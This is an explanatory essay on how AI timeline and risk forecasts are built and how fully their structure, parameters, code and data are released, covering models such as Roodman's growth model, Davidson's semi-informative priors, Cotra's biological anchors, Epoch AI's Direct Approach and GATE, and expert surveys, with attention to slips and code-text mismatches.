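# Published and merely described models behind AI timelines and risk estimates

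## What a forecasting model consists of and what its authors can release

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates and quote the median, the date by which they think the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. A risk estimate is a probability that AI causes a stated harm, such as human extinction, or a judgement of the range that probability falls in, such as "low". Some people reach these estimates by weighing arguments in their heads, while others build a model. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a guide for people who produce or commission government analysis, describes a model as a tool for studying part of the real world, often one that turns data and assumptions into numerical estimates. A model's parameters are the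 numbers it takes as input. A modeller may measure a parameter, such as the past growth of computing power, or estimate it by judgement.

A forecast is hard to interpret unless its milestone is clear. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The median answer was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The group forecasts narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

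Modellers commonly turn inputs into a date by extrapolating a growing quantity until it crosses a threshold that stands for the milestone. The quantity can be revenue. The AI Futures Project calculates that if leading AI companies earn about $20 billion a year and their revenue grows 4.1-fold annually, it will reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Other modellers extrapolate effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to the estimated amount that human-level AI would need. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts an AI will succeed with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent.

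A risk model may instead multiply probabilities. Suppose someone puts the chance that companies build a certain kind of AI by 2040 at 80 percent, the chance that it then escapes human control at 25 percent, and the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe at 20 percent. The product is 4 percent. A reader who has all three factors and thinks the last one should be 50 percent gets 10 percent, and both people know that they disagree about the last factor. If they had only the 4 percent, they might not discover this even after a long argument. A verdict such as "low" may involve no arithmetic, in which case its authors can release only the argument and evidence behind it.

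### What each part lets a reader check

Forecasters can release six things separately: the model's structure (its equations), the code, the parameter values with the reasons for them, the input data, the version history, and any final judgement that overrides the model's output. A hypothetical forecast illustrates roughly how useful each one is.

A forecaster might announce that by January 2032 an AI will manage software tasks that take a person a full working year. An outsider can ask what counts as managing, compare the date with other people's dates, and wait. The outsider can't tell from the announcement whether January 2032 is a median or a date by which the forecaster feels nearly sure it will happen.

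Now the forecaster adds the equation:

t = D × log₂(K ÷ H)

Here H is the length of task the AI manages today, K is the threshold, D is the time the length takes to double, and t is the wait. The logarithm counts the doublings between H and K. Even without the values, a reader can see that the forecaster has assumed that D never changes, and has left out both a possible shortage of chips and the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. An error in D changes the wait in proportion, so if D is twice as long, the wait is too. Raising the threshold eightfold adds only three doublings. The reader can't work out the inputs from the answer, because different inputs can give the same wait. For example, ten doublings of six months and five doublings of a year both take 60 months.

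The next component is the parameter values. In January 2027 the AI manages two-hour tasks, the threshold is 2,048 hours, and the length of task it can manage doubles every six months. Reaching the threshold therefore takes ten doublings, or 60 months, which gives a date of January 2032. But six months and 2,048 hours are central guesses. The forecaster also gives an 80 percent range for each parameter, from four to nine months for the doubling time and from 256 to 16,384 hours for the threshold. Forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation to turn this uncertainty into a range of dates. The computer draws a doubling time and a threshold at random from their distributions, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The distribution of those dates is the forecast. If both parameters follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the median is about the end of 2031, and 80 percent of the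 dates fall between late 2029 and early 2035, a range the headline omitted.

A reader who wants to know why the forecaster chose four to nine months needs the reasons as well as the numbers. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to keep an assumptions log, which records each assumption, how reliable it is, how it affects the result, when and why it was made, and who signed it off. A similar log seems especially useful in AI forecasting, where many inputs have no data behind them. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

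Code shows what the computer actually did. *Learning from reproducing computational results* quotes Peng's 2011 argument that computer code gives more detail about an analysis than journals' prose descriptions of experiments do. In the invented forecast, the code would show whether the program draws the two parameters independently or pairs fast doubling with a low threshold, and what it does with a draw that leads to an absurd date, details that few people would think to write down. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* points out that to get exactly the same figures from scientific code, a reader also needs a record of the software environment and the starting state of the random-number generator.

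If the forecaster got the six-month doubling time by fitting a trend to dated test results, anyone with that input data can refit the trend, drop a doubtful point, or start a year later. A version history explains why a forecast moved. When the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), it listed a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon data among its reasons. Someone comparing only the old and new medians could not have told whether the data had changed or the forecasters had revised their views.

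The final judgement is easy to overlook because it sits outside the model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the group's model with his own parameters in December 2025 and got a median of late 2030, but his actual forecast was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project says he chose the later date mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that the model leaves out. Rerunning the code therefore won't reproduce Lifland's forecast, and readers have to rely on his stated reasons for the additional year and a half.

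### Published, partly published and described models

A model is published if its structure, parameters, and any code and input data are public, so that an outsider can rerun it. It is partly published if its authors release some of these and withhold others, for example by releasing the code but keeping the test tasks private. It is described if the public knows it only from prose, charts or headline numbers. Authors can also redact a document, which means removing some of their own information from the version they publish.

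A reanalysis is a new calculation that an outsider makes from a model's data or code. Publishing the data or code makes a reanalysis much easier, though a patient reader can sometimes reconstruct enough from a chart to attempt one without the original files. The labels "published" and "merely described" refer only to how much of a model outsiders can access, not to how carefully it was made.

### Slips, mismatches and doubtful assumptions

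A slip is a place where the program fails to do what its author intended. If the programmer of the invented forecast had typed a natural logarithm instead of the equation's base-two logarithm, the ten doublings would have become 6.9 and the headline date would have been mid-2030. A reader could catch this by hand from the equation and the values because the model is so small. With dozens of parameters and a simulation loop, hand calculation is impractical, and the reader needs the code or the working spreadsheet.

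Running the code is not enough, either. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, proposed that independent checkers run the computations behind research articles as part of peer review, and demonstrated the system on 25 publications. Such a check can establish that the files produce the published numbers, but it would reproduce mid-2030 every time, so someone still has to read the line of code that contains the logarithm.

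In a mismatch, the code may run as its programmer intended, but the write-up describes something else. Suppose the text of the invented forecast gives a constant doubling time, while the code makes each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. This superexponential (faster than exponential) growth shortens the wait from 60 months to about 39 and moves the date to spring 2030. A programmer looking for bugs would find none, because the problem is visible only when someone compares the code with the text. An outside reader found mismatches this way in the timelines model behind AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

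Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between text and code from 72 scientific papers and sorted them by form. The code may follow a different logic from the text, contain an important step that the text leaves out, or lack a step that the text describes. They exclude ordinary bugs and default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can switch to the paper's values. They attribute mismatches to one person writing the paper and another the program, somebody simplifying the text for readability, or somebody updating the code and forgetting the manuscript. They conclude that public code guarantees neither reproducibility nor agreement with the text.

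A reader who has both the paper and the code may still miss mismatches between them. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on the same collection. A single AI agent that inspected each paper and its code found 59 percent of the known mismatches. A team of agents using the same underlying model, some working from the paper to the code and others from the code to the paper, found 80 percent. The gain was largest for steps that the paper omits, which makes sense because a reader who starts from the paper has no reason to look for them. These are mostly machine-learning papers, often with far longer code than a forecasting model needs, so the percentages may not apply to forecasting models.

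A model can rest on a doubtful assumption even when its code has no errors and its write-up is accurate. For example, a long test task with clean instructions and an automatic score may be a poor stand-in for a year of real programming. If the threshold should be eight times higher for that reason, the forecast would move 18 months later. To raise this objection, a critic needs to know the model's structure and parameter values, ideally the reasons for them, and something about programming that isn't in the model's files. A clear description of the model can be enough, so critics can raise objections of this kind even when the code is unpublished. Code helps mainly by showing how much the forecast changes when the assumption does. The Government Analysis Function makes a related distinction between verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification,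 and validation, which checks that it suits its intended purpose. Slips and mismatches are matters for verification, and doubtful assumptions are mostly matters for validation.

### A precedent from economics

In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that among 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged −0.1 percent a year when public debt exceeded 90 percent of annual output, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 percent at lower levels of debt. Supporters of austerity cited the result widely. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the figures. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him the working spreadsheet.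 In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that the spreadsheet's averaging formula stopped five rows early, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. After correcting this and other problems, they calculated average growth of 2.2 percent a year when debt exceeded 90 percent of output.

The missing rows explain only a small part of that difference. When Herndon and colleagues put only the spreadsheet error back into their corrected calculation, the average fell from 2.2 to 1.9 percent. Two other choices had a larger combined effect. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without mentioning it in the paper, and had weighted every country equally however many years it contributed. New Zealand's one remaining year, at −7.6 percent, therefore counted as much as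 Britain's 19 years at 2.4 percent. Those two choices alone lower the average to 0.3 percent. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the spreadsheet error and restored two New Zealand years that their summary table had listed as included. Their corrected average was 1.0 or 2.0 percent, depending on which growth series they used for New Zealand. They rejected the criticism of their weighting.

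## Which influential forecasts released code, parameters and data

In two popular books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when AI would reach human level. In the 1999 book he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and so estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He then extends the historical fall in the price of computing until a personal computer reaches that capacity, around 2020, and adds some years for software to get 2029. The method is little more than multiplication, so a reader can check it on paper and replace any number that looks wrong. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also compared computers with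 the brain. Moravec forecast in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, so the method can produce very different dates.

Later forecasters often released more. Four of them worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extrapolated economic growth, and Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train human-level AI. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) based its forecast on how long researchers had already tried to build AGI, and Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe. The research institute Epoch AI coded a later Davidson model, presented it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and built two models of its own, the Direct Approach and GATE.

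The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned panels of experts and experienced forecasters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued for his dates in an essay. The table also includes METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the timelines model behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), that model's successor from the AI Futures Project, and the risk reports of the AI company Anthropic.

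A question mark after an entry means it lacks confirmation from the author's own page or repository. A question mark alone means the answer is unknown.

| Forecast | What it estimates | Structure stated | Parameters stated | Code public | Data public | Still maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (1999, 2005) | Date of human-level AI | Yes? | Yes? | No? | In charts? | New book in 2024? |
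| AI Impacts surveys (2016–2023) | Dates and risks, from researchers' answers | Yes? | Not applicable | ? | Anonymised answers? | ? |
| Roodman (2020) | Year in which economic growth explodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Cotra (2020) | Date when computing power suffices for human-level AI | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | ? |
| Davidson (2021) | Probability of AGI by a given year | Yes | Yes | Web tool; code ? | Inputs in the report | ? |
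| Carlsmith (2021) | Probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 | Yes? | Yes? | Not applicable | Not applicable | ? |
| Forecasting Research Institute panels (2022–June 2026) | Dates and risks, from panel answers | Yes? | Not applicable | ? | ? | Yes? |
| Davidson's takeoff model, coded by Epoch AI (2023) | Speed at which AI transforms the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI (2023) | Date of transformative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No; last logged change March 2024 |
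| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Date of AGI | In prose? | Partly? | No? | No? | No? |
| Time horizons, METR (2025) | Length of task AI can complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Results yes; some tasks private | Yes; log runs to May 2026 |
| GATE, Epoch AI (2025) | Paths of automation and growth | Yes | Yes | No? | Sources cited | Documentation only? |
| AI 2027 timelines model, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) | Date of superhuman coding AI | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | ? | Replaced by the next model |
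| AI Futures Model, AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Dates of coding and research automation | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes; update in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's risk reports, with METR's reviews (from 2025) | Level of risk, such as "low" | Prose argument? | No? | No? | Partly redacted? | Yes? |

### A growth model that outsiders can refit

Roodman studied the world economy and considered AI only as the most likely cause of another acceleration. His data on gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) run from an estimated $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The early figures are rough, and the first is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

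Over this period the economy has tended to double faster as it has grown. If the growth rate rises in proportion to a power b of output, a smooth version of the curve reaches infinity in

T = 1 ÷ (b × g)

years, where g is the current growth rate. With b at 0.5 and growth at 4 percent, for example, T is 50 years. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and got an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke, and it has now passed.

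Roodman added random shocks to the curve to represent events such as plagues and wars, and fitted it to his data. His median year for infinite output, starting from 2019, is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. The chance is so small because the calculation allows for random events and imprecise parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that economic history is unstable and could end in a boom or a collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then shrank.

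He also reported where the model fits badly. For a series of dates, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were accurate, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. The recent misses matter most for the forecast because they mean growth has lately been slower than the curve behind the 2047 forecast implies.

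Roodman put his data and code on GitHub. The code needs Stata, a commercial statistics program, but Davidson wrote a version in Python, which is free. A critic who believes that growth slowed permanently after 1990 can change the data series or the equation and see how much the forecast date of 2047 changes.

### Davidson's inputs and the reasons for them

Davidson's 2021 model has almost no data to release. He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n failed trials, the rule gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. If each year since the field of AI began in 1956 counts as a trial, 64 failures give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

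Davidson considers this too high, because the same rule would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year. He lets the user choose that first chance. If it is 1 in X, then under his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower expectations, the chance in the next trial becomes

1 ÷ (X + n)

His central choice is X = 300, which gives about 4 percent by 2036. He considers values from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, based on how often ambitious technologies have succeeded.

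If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research done, rather than a year, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 percent. If it is a fixed percentage increase in computing power, the estimate rises to 15 percent. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a starting weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. After adjusting them for the failed trials so far, he gets an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

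The forecast is therefore subjective but easy to dispute. The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input, so two people who disagree can start by comparing their values for it. Davidson also published reviews by three academics and a web tool in which readers can enter their own values. Tom Adamczewski, who built the tool, checked the report's calculations. It is unclear whether the tool's code is public, but a reader could rebuild the simpler versions of the model in a spreadsheet.

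Davidson calculates his 20 percent from the product of the yearly chances of failure. He says this covers 16 trials, but the fractions he prints, from 65/66 to 81/82, cover 17. The result is about 20 percent either way.

### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI released the code for the Direct Approach but apparently not for GATE, which is the newer and more complicated of the two.

The Direct Approach uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's errors to the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI extrapolates the law to the point where an expert would need to read a very long text to tell the AI's scientific writing from a human's. This gives T, the number of calculations needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

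A × I × F > T

where A is the gain from better algorithms since 2022, I is spending on the largest training run, and F is the number of calculations a dollar buys. The program runs this as a Monte Carlo simulation. With the default inputs, Epoch AI reports a 57 percent chance by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100, with a median of 2029. It presents these as the result of continuing current trends and not as its considered view.

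Some of the model's inputs come from measured trends, and others come from polls of Epoch AI's staff. One polled input, the length of text an expert must read, has an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (pieces of words). Epoch AI published its equations and the distributions from the polls, so outsiders can rerun the model, but they can't see individual answers.

Epoch AI also kept a dated log of changes. In August 2023 it fixed a bug that had made the computing requirement far too low in a small share of simulations. In October it revised its inputs for spending and algorithmic progress. In January 2024 it removed a step that had made the probabilities add up to 100 percent by 2100, which meant the earlier charts had in effect assumed that transformative AI would arrive this century.

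The revisions did not update the whole write-up. The main text now has spending on the largest training runs growing by 146 to 246 percent a year, but the appendix that specifies the simulation still uses a distribution centred on 62.7 percent, with an 80 percent range of 34 to 91 percent, which the log lists as the old value. The text also caps the gain from specialised chips at 250-fold, but the printed equation takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, which makes 250 a minimum. Epoch AI keeps the program in a public repository, so readers can check which version it runs.

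Publication didn't make the model easy to follow. Convergence Analysis had the report, the interactive model and a Python notebook, but still found the approach "hard to understand intuitively" and wrote its own explanation, *Now THIS is forecasting*, in May 2024. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) had earlier explained Davidson's report with diagrams.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the whole economy in which investment buys computing power and research, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner who can foresee the results decides each year how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. The paper gives the equations and lists most parameters with a default, a range and a reason. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025),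 came with a web page where anyone could change the settings and run the model.

Neither that announcement nor the later documentation links to GATE's code. The code may be in one of Epoch AI's more than two dozen public repositories, but this is unconfirmed. On this evidence, GATE is partly published.

The missing code matters more here than it would for Davidson's report, because no formula gives the planner's best plan. A program has to search for it by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to improve the result. This search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but far from the best. Erdil and colleagues' account of the search still contains a drafting note suggesting that someone explain how they avoid "getting stuck at a local optimum". Epoch AI warned users of the web page that some results might be errors of the search, and suggested changing the settings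 slightly to see whether the answer changed sharply. Without the code, an outsider could do little else to tell a failed search from a real consequence of the assumptions.

The written sources also give conflicting defaults. Erdil and colleagues' table caps gains from better algorithms at 10,000-fold, while the accompanying explanation gives 100,000-fold. A larger discrepancy concerns hardware research, where λ measures how much extra spending speeds up progress and φ measures how much progress slows as the easy improvements run out. The paper uses 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for φ, a ratio of about 1.8. Epoch AI's documentation gives the same λ but a ratio of 5.2, which would make φ about 0.027. After a thousandfold improvement in hardware with spending unchanged, the paper's φ slows progress by about 41 percent and the documentation's by about 17 percent, before physical limits are counted. The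 5.2 may refer to researchers' labour rather than money, since the paper derives its φ that way, but only the program would show which value the web page used. Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the parameters that matter most.

Outsiders could still dispute the results. On the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, and the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* centred their episode about the model on that figure. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, agreed that it was extremely unlikely to be correct. The same settings put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, many times what companies were spending. The model already included three optional adjustments that slow growth, to account for uncertain investors, companies that can't capture the full benefit of their research, and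 workers who can't change jobs. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were wary of adding more, because a modeller who keeps making adjustments until the output looks reasonable may only be choosing the answer.

Their openness about this seems to me to be worth more than a tuned headline figure would have been.

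In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the model's cost assumptions controversial but valued its explicit equations as "a starting point to argue about".

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had edited GATE's documentation to remove the invitation to try the web page. It had switched off the Direct Approach's interactive features in March 2024, when it redesigned its website, but in that case it left a link to the code.

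### Surveys and panels

A survey has no equation to publish, so the individual answers are the useful thing to release. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for their forecasts, and released anonymised answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

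AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of nearly the same question. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with medians of about 2061 and 2138.

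The gap could have come from the statistical method. Each respondent gave only three points, such as the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, so the published medians depend partly on the type of curve. Adamczewski used the released answers to test this in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He replaced the original curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's points, and the combined results barely changed. The gap therefore seems to come from the answers themselves.

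The answers don't show why the wording matters so much. The occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have brought to mind obstacles that "every task" did not. Adamczewski also found that others had quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He recommended combining the two questions into one estimate and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. Someone with only the published medians could have noticed the gap but not ruled out curve fitting as its cause or calculated a combined estimate.

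The Forecasting Research Institute works with smaller groups and asks for reasons as well as numbers. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) exchanged arguments over several months. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The written arguments help explain the disagreement, but a reader can't change one assumption and recalculate the forecast. Some of the tournament's other forecasts could be used as inputs to a model. For example, a reader could enter the panel's forecast of the cost of the largest AI training runs into Epoch AI's program for the Direct Approach.

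### Who releases most

In the table, every forecast with confirmed public code comes from a non-profit research group or a grant-maker. Survey organisations can release little besides the answers they collect. Aschenbrenner's essay and Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders the least to rerun. The differences are partly due to the type of work, since Carlsmith's and Kurzweil's estimates need no program. Unlike research institutes, companies also have commercial and security reasons to withhold evidence.

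Forecasters have released more of their code, parameters and data since Kurzweil's books, but the increase hasn't been steady. Roodman's 2020 model is still among the most complete releases in the table, and Epoch AI released less for GATE in 2025 than it had for the Direct Approach in 2023. The table has only fifteen entries, chosen for their influence, so it can't establish a trend for the whole field. The quality of releases also varies. In March 2025, Epoch AI's listing of the public repository for Davidson's takeoff model still included a note advising people not to look at the code yet.

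Few authors still use the open models they released. METR logged new measurements and a correction to its method between January and May 2026, and the AI Futures Project published revised forecasts in April and August. Most of the older models are no longer updated, so rerunning one today gives a forecast from the year of its last revision.

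## Cotra's biological anchors forecast and the models built on it

Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The grant-maker probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), so its view of timelines mattered to the whole field. Cotra posted a draft report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. The draft is over 200 pages long with the appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

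Biological anchors is a published model. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) links to a Python notebook that estimates how much computation transformative AI (TAI) would need and a template spreadsheet that converts the estimate into dates. Cotra also released the data behind her hardware price trend and three completed forecasts, which she labelled best guess, conservative and aggressive. Readers could enter their own values, and the organisation Ought connected the notebook to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could see each other's values. Cotra asked people not to circulate the report's main charts on social media, explaining in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the report might contain errors and did not give Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

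### From brains to a date

Cotra counted a system as transformative if it would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30. Nobody knew how much computation developers would need to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, so she took six guesses from biology, called them anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a person takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach peak productivity, growing up takes 10²⁴ calculations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. She called that factor somewhat arbitrary. She then raised the median to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford training runs near the low end of the resulting range and had not produced anything transformative.

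Three other anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, trained much as developers trained networks in 2020. The computation needed is

C = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of calculations the network makes per second of thinking, and P is the number of internal settings that training adjusts. The last part of the formula, a scaling law, estimates how many examples the network must learn from. H, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network was an improvement. This takes about a second for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that is learning how to master new skills. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long ranges.

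For the medium range, F is 10¹⁶, P is 3 × 10¹⁴ and H is about 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds. The formula then gives 2 × 10³⁵ calculations. The median in Cotra's Monte Carlo simulation is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

| Anchor | Basis | Median calculations needed | Weight | Median affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 |
| Short horizon | Network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2037 |
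| Genome | As many settings as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | Network with feedback within 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon | Network with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2063 |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2078 |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% | Not this century |

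The dates in the last column come from a simplified version of her spreadsheet, which continues each trend until it reaches its ceiling. With her inputs, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations in 2025 and the largest training run costs $1 billion, so that run can use 4 × 10²⁶ calculations. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times as many, or about 26 doublings. Hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every two years. Together these provide 1.4 doublings a year, which would close the gap in a little under 19 years. Shortly before then, spending reaches her ceiling of 1 percent of the leading economy's output, which delays the date to 2044.

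Her overall median was later, about 2050, because each anchor has a wide distribution. In 2044 developers can afford only the cheaper half of the medium-horizon range, and a quarter of the total weight is on the long-horizon and evolution anchors. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 percent with conservative inputs, 18 percent with best-guess inputs and 45 percent with aggressive inputs.

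Cotra's report contains two slips that a reader can find without opening the notebook. In a side calculation about learning video games, the equation uses 10¹¹ for P, the number of settings, which would make the training run cost about $4 billion. The stated cost of $200 million matches the 3 × 10⁹ settings she gives just above. She also starts the long-horizon range at 8.8 hours, although its median and width imply a start of 1.7 weeks. Neither slip seems to affect the forecast.

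### Readers who changed the inputs

Cotra had spent most of her time on the anchors, but many critics focused on the other inputs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) disputed her figures for hardware prices, algorithms and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist compared the results with and without Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and concluded that the elaborate model's results mostly reflected its assumption that the law would continue.

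Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, entered his own values into Cotra's model and got a median of 2036. He also published a more personal forecast in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, adjusting the anchor weights to account for things the model omits, such as wars and pandemics. He told readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final distribution. Anyone could reproduce his curve, but the inputs no longer represented the quantities they were labelled as.

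The Forecasting Research Institute, with Rose Hadshar, did the most systematic rerun of Cotra's model. It entered superforecasters' answers from its 2022 tournament into her spreadsheet and kept her anchors and weights. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' values with Cotra's.

| Input from 2025 | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
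| Time for hardware prices to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's inputs gave a 46 percent chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2050, while the superforecasters' inputs gave 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. The superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, but they also expected low spending and a slower fall in prices, which more than offset it. Their inputs move the medium-horizon date in the simplified calculation above from 2044 to about 2080. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of actual prices and training costs had already shown some of the superforecasters' figures to be wrong, even though those figures were two years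 newer than Cotra's.

The superforecasters did not believe the result either. In the main part of the tournament, their median probability that annual economic growth would exceed 15 percent by 2100 was 2.75 percent. Cotra's spreadsheet, with their numbers in it, gave 60 percent for a system that could raise growth to about 30 percent. Differences over prices or spending can't explain most of the gap, because the rerun already used their views on both. They must have doubted either the anchors or the claim that affordable computation would lead to a transformed economy. I think this is the best evidence that the model's openness made the disagreement more precise, though much of it remained unresolved.

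Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, recalls changing each value in the spreadsheet to what he thought was correct and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions and said he did too. Readers can't tell from the files whether the intuition or the inputs came first.

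### Critics who rejected the framework

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that changing the inputs could not fix the method. He saw little reason why the computation in a brain or in evolution should indicate how much an artificial system needs. He also expected researchers to discover new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, and they would have plenty of time to do so if existing methods would take until the 2050s. His own timelines were therefore shorter. He needed only a description of the method to make this argument, and rerunning the model could not have answered it.

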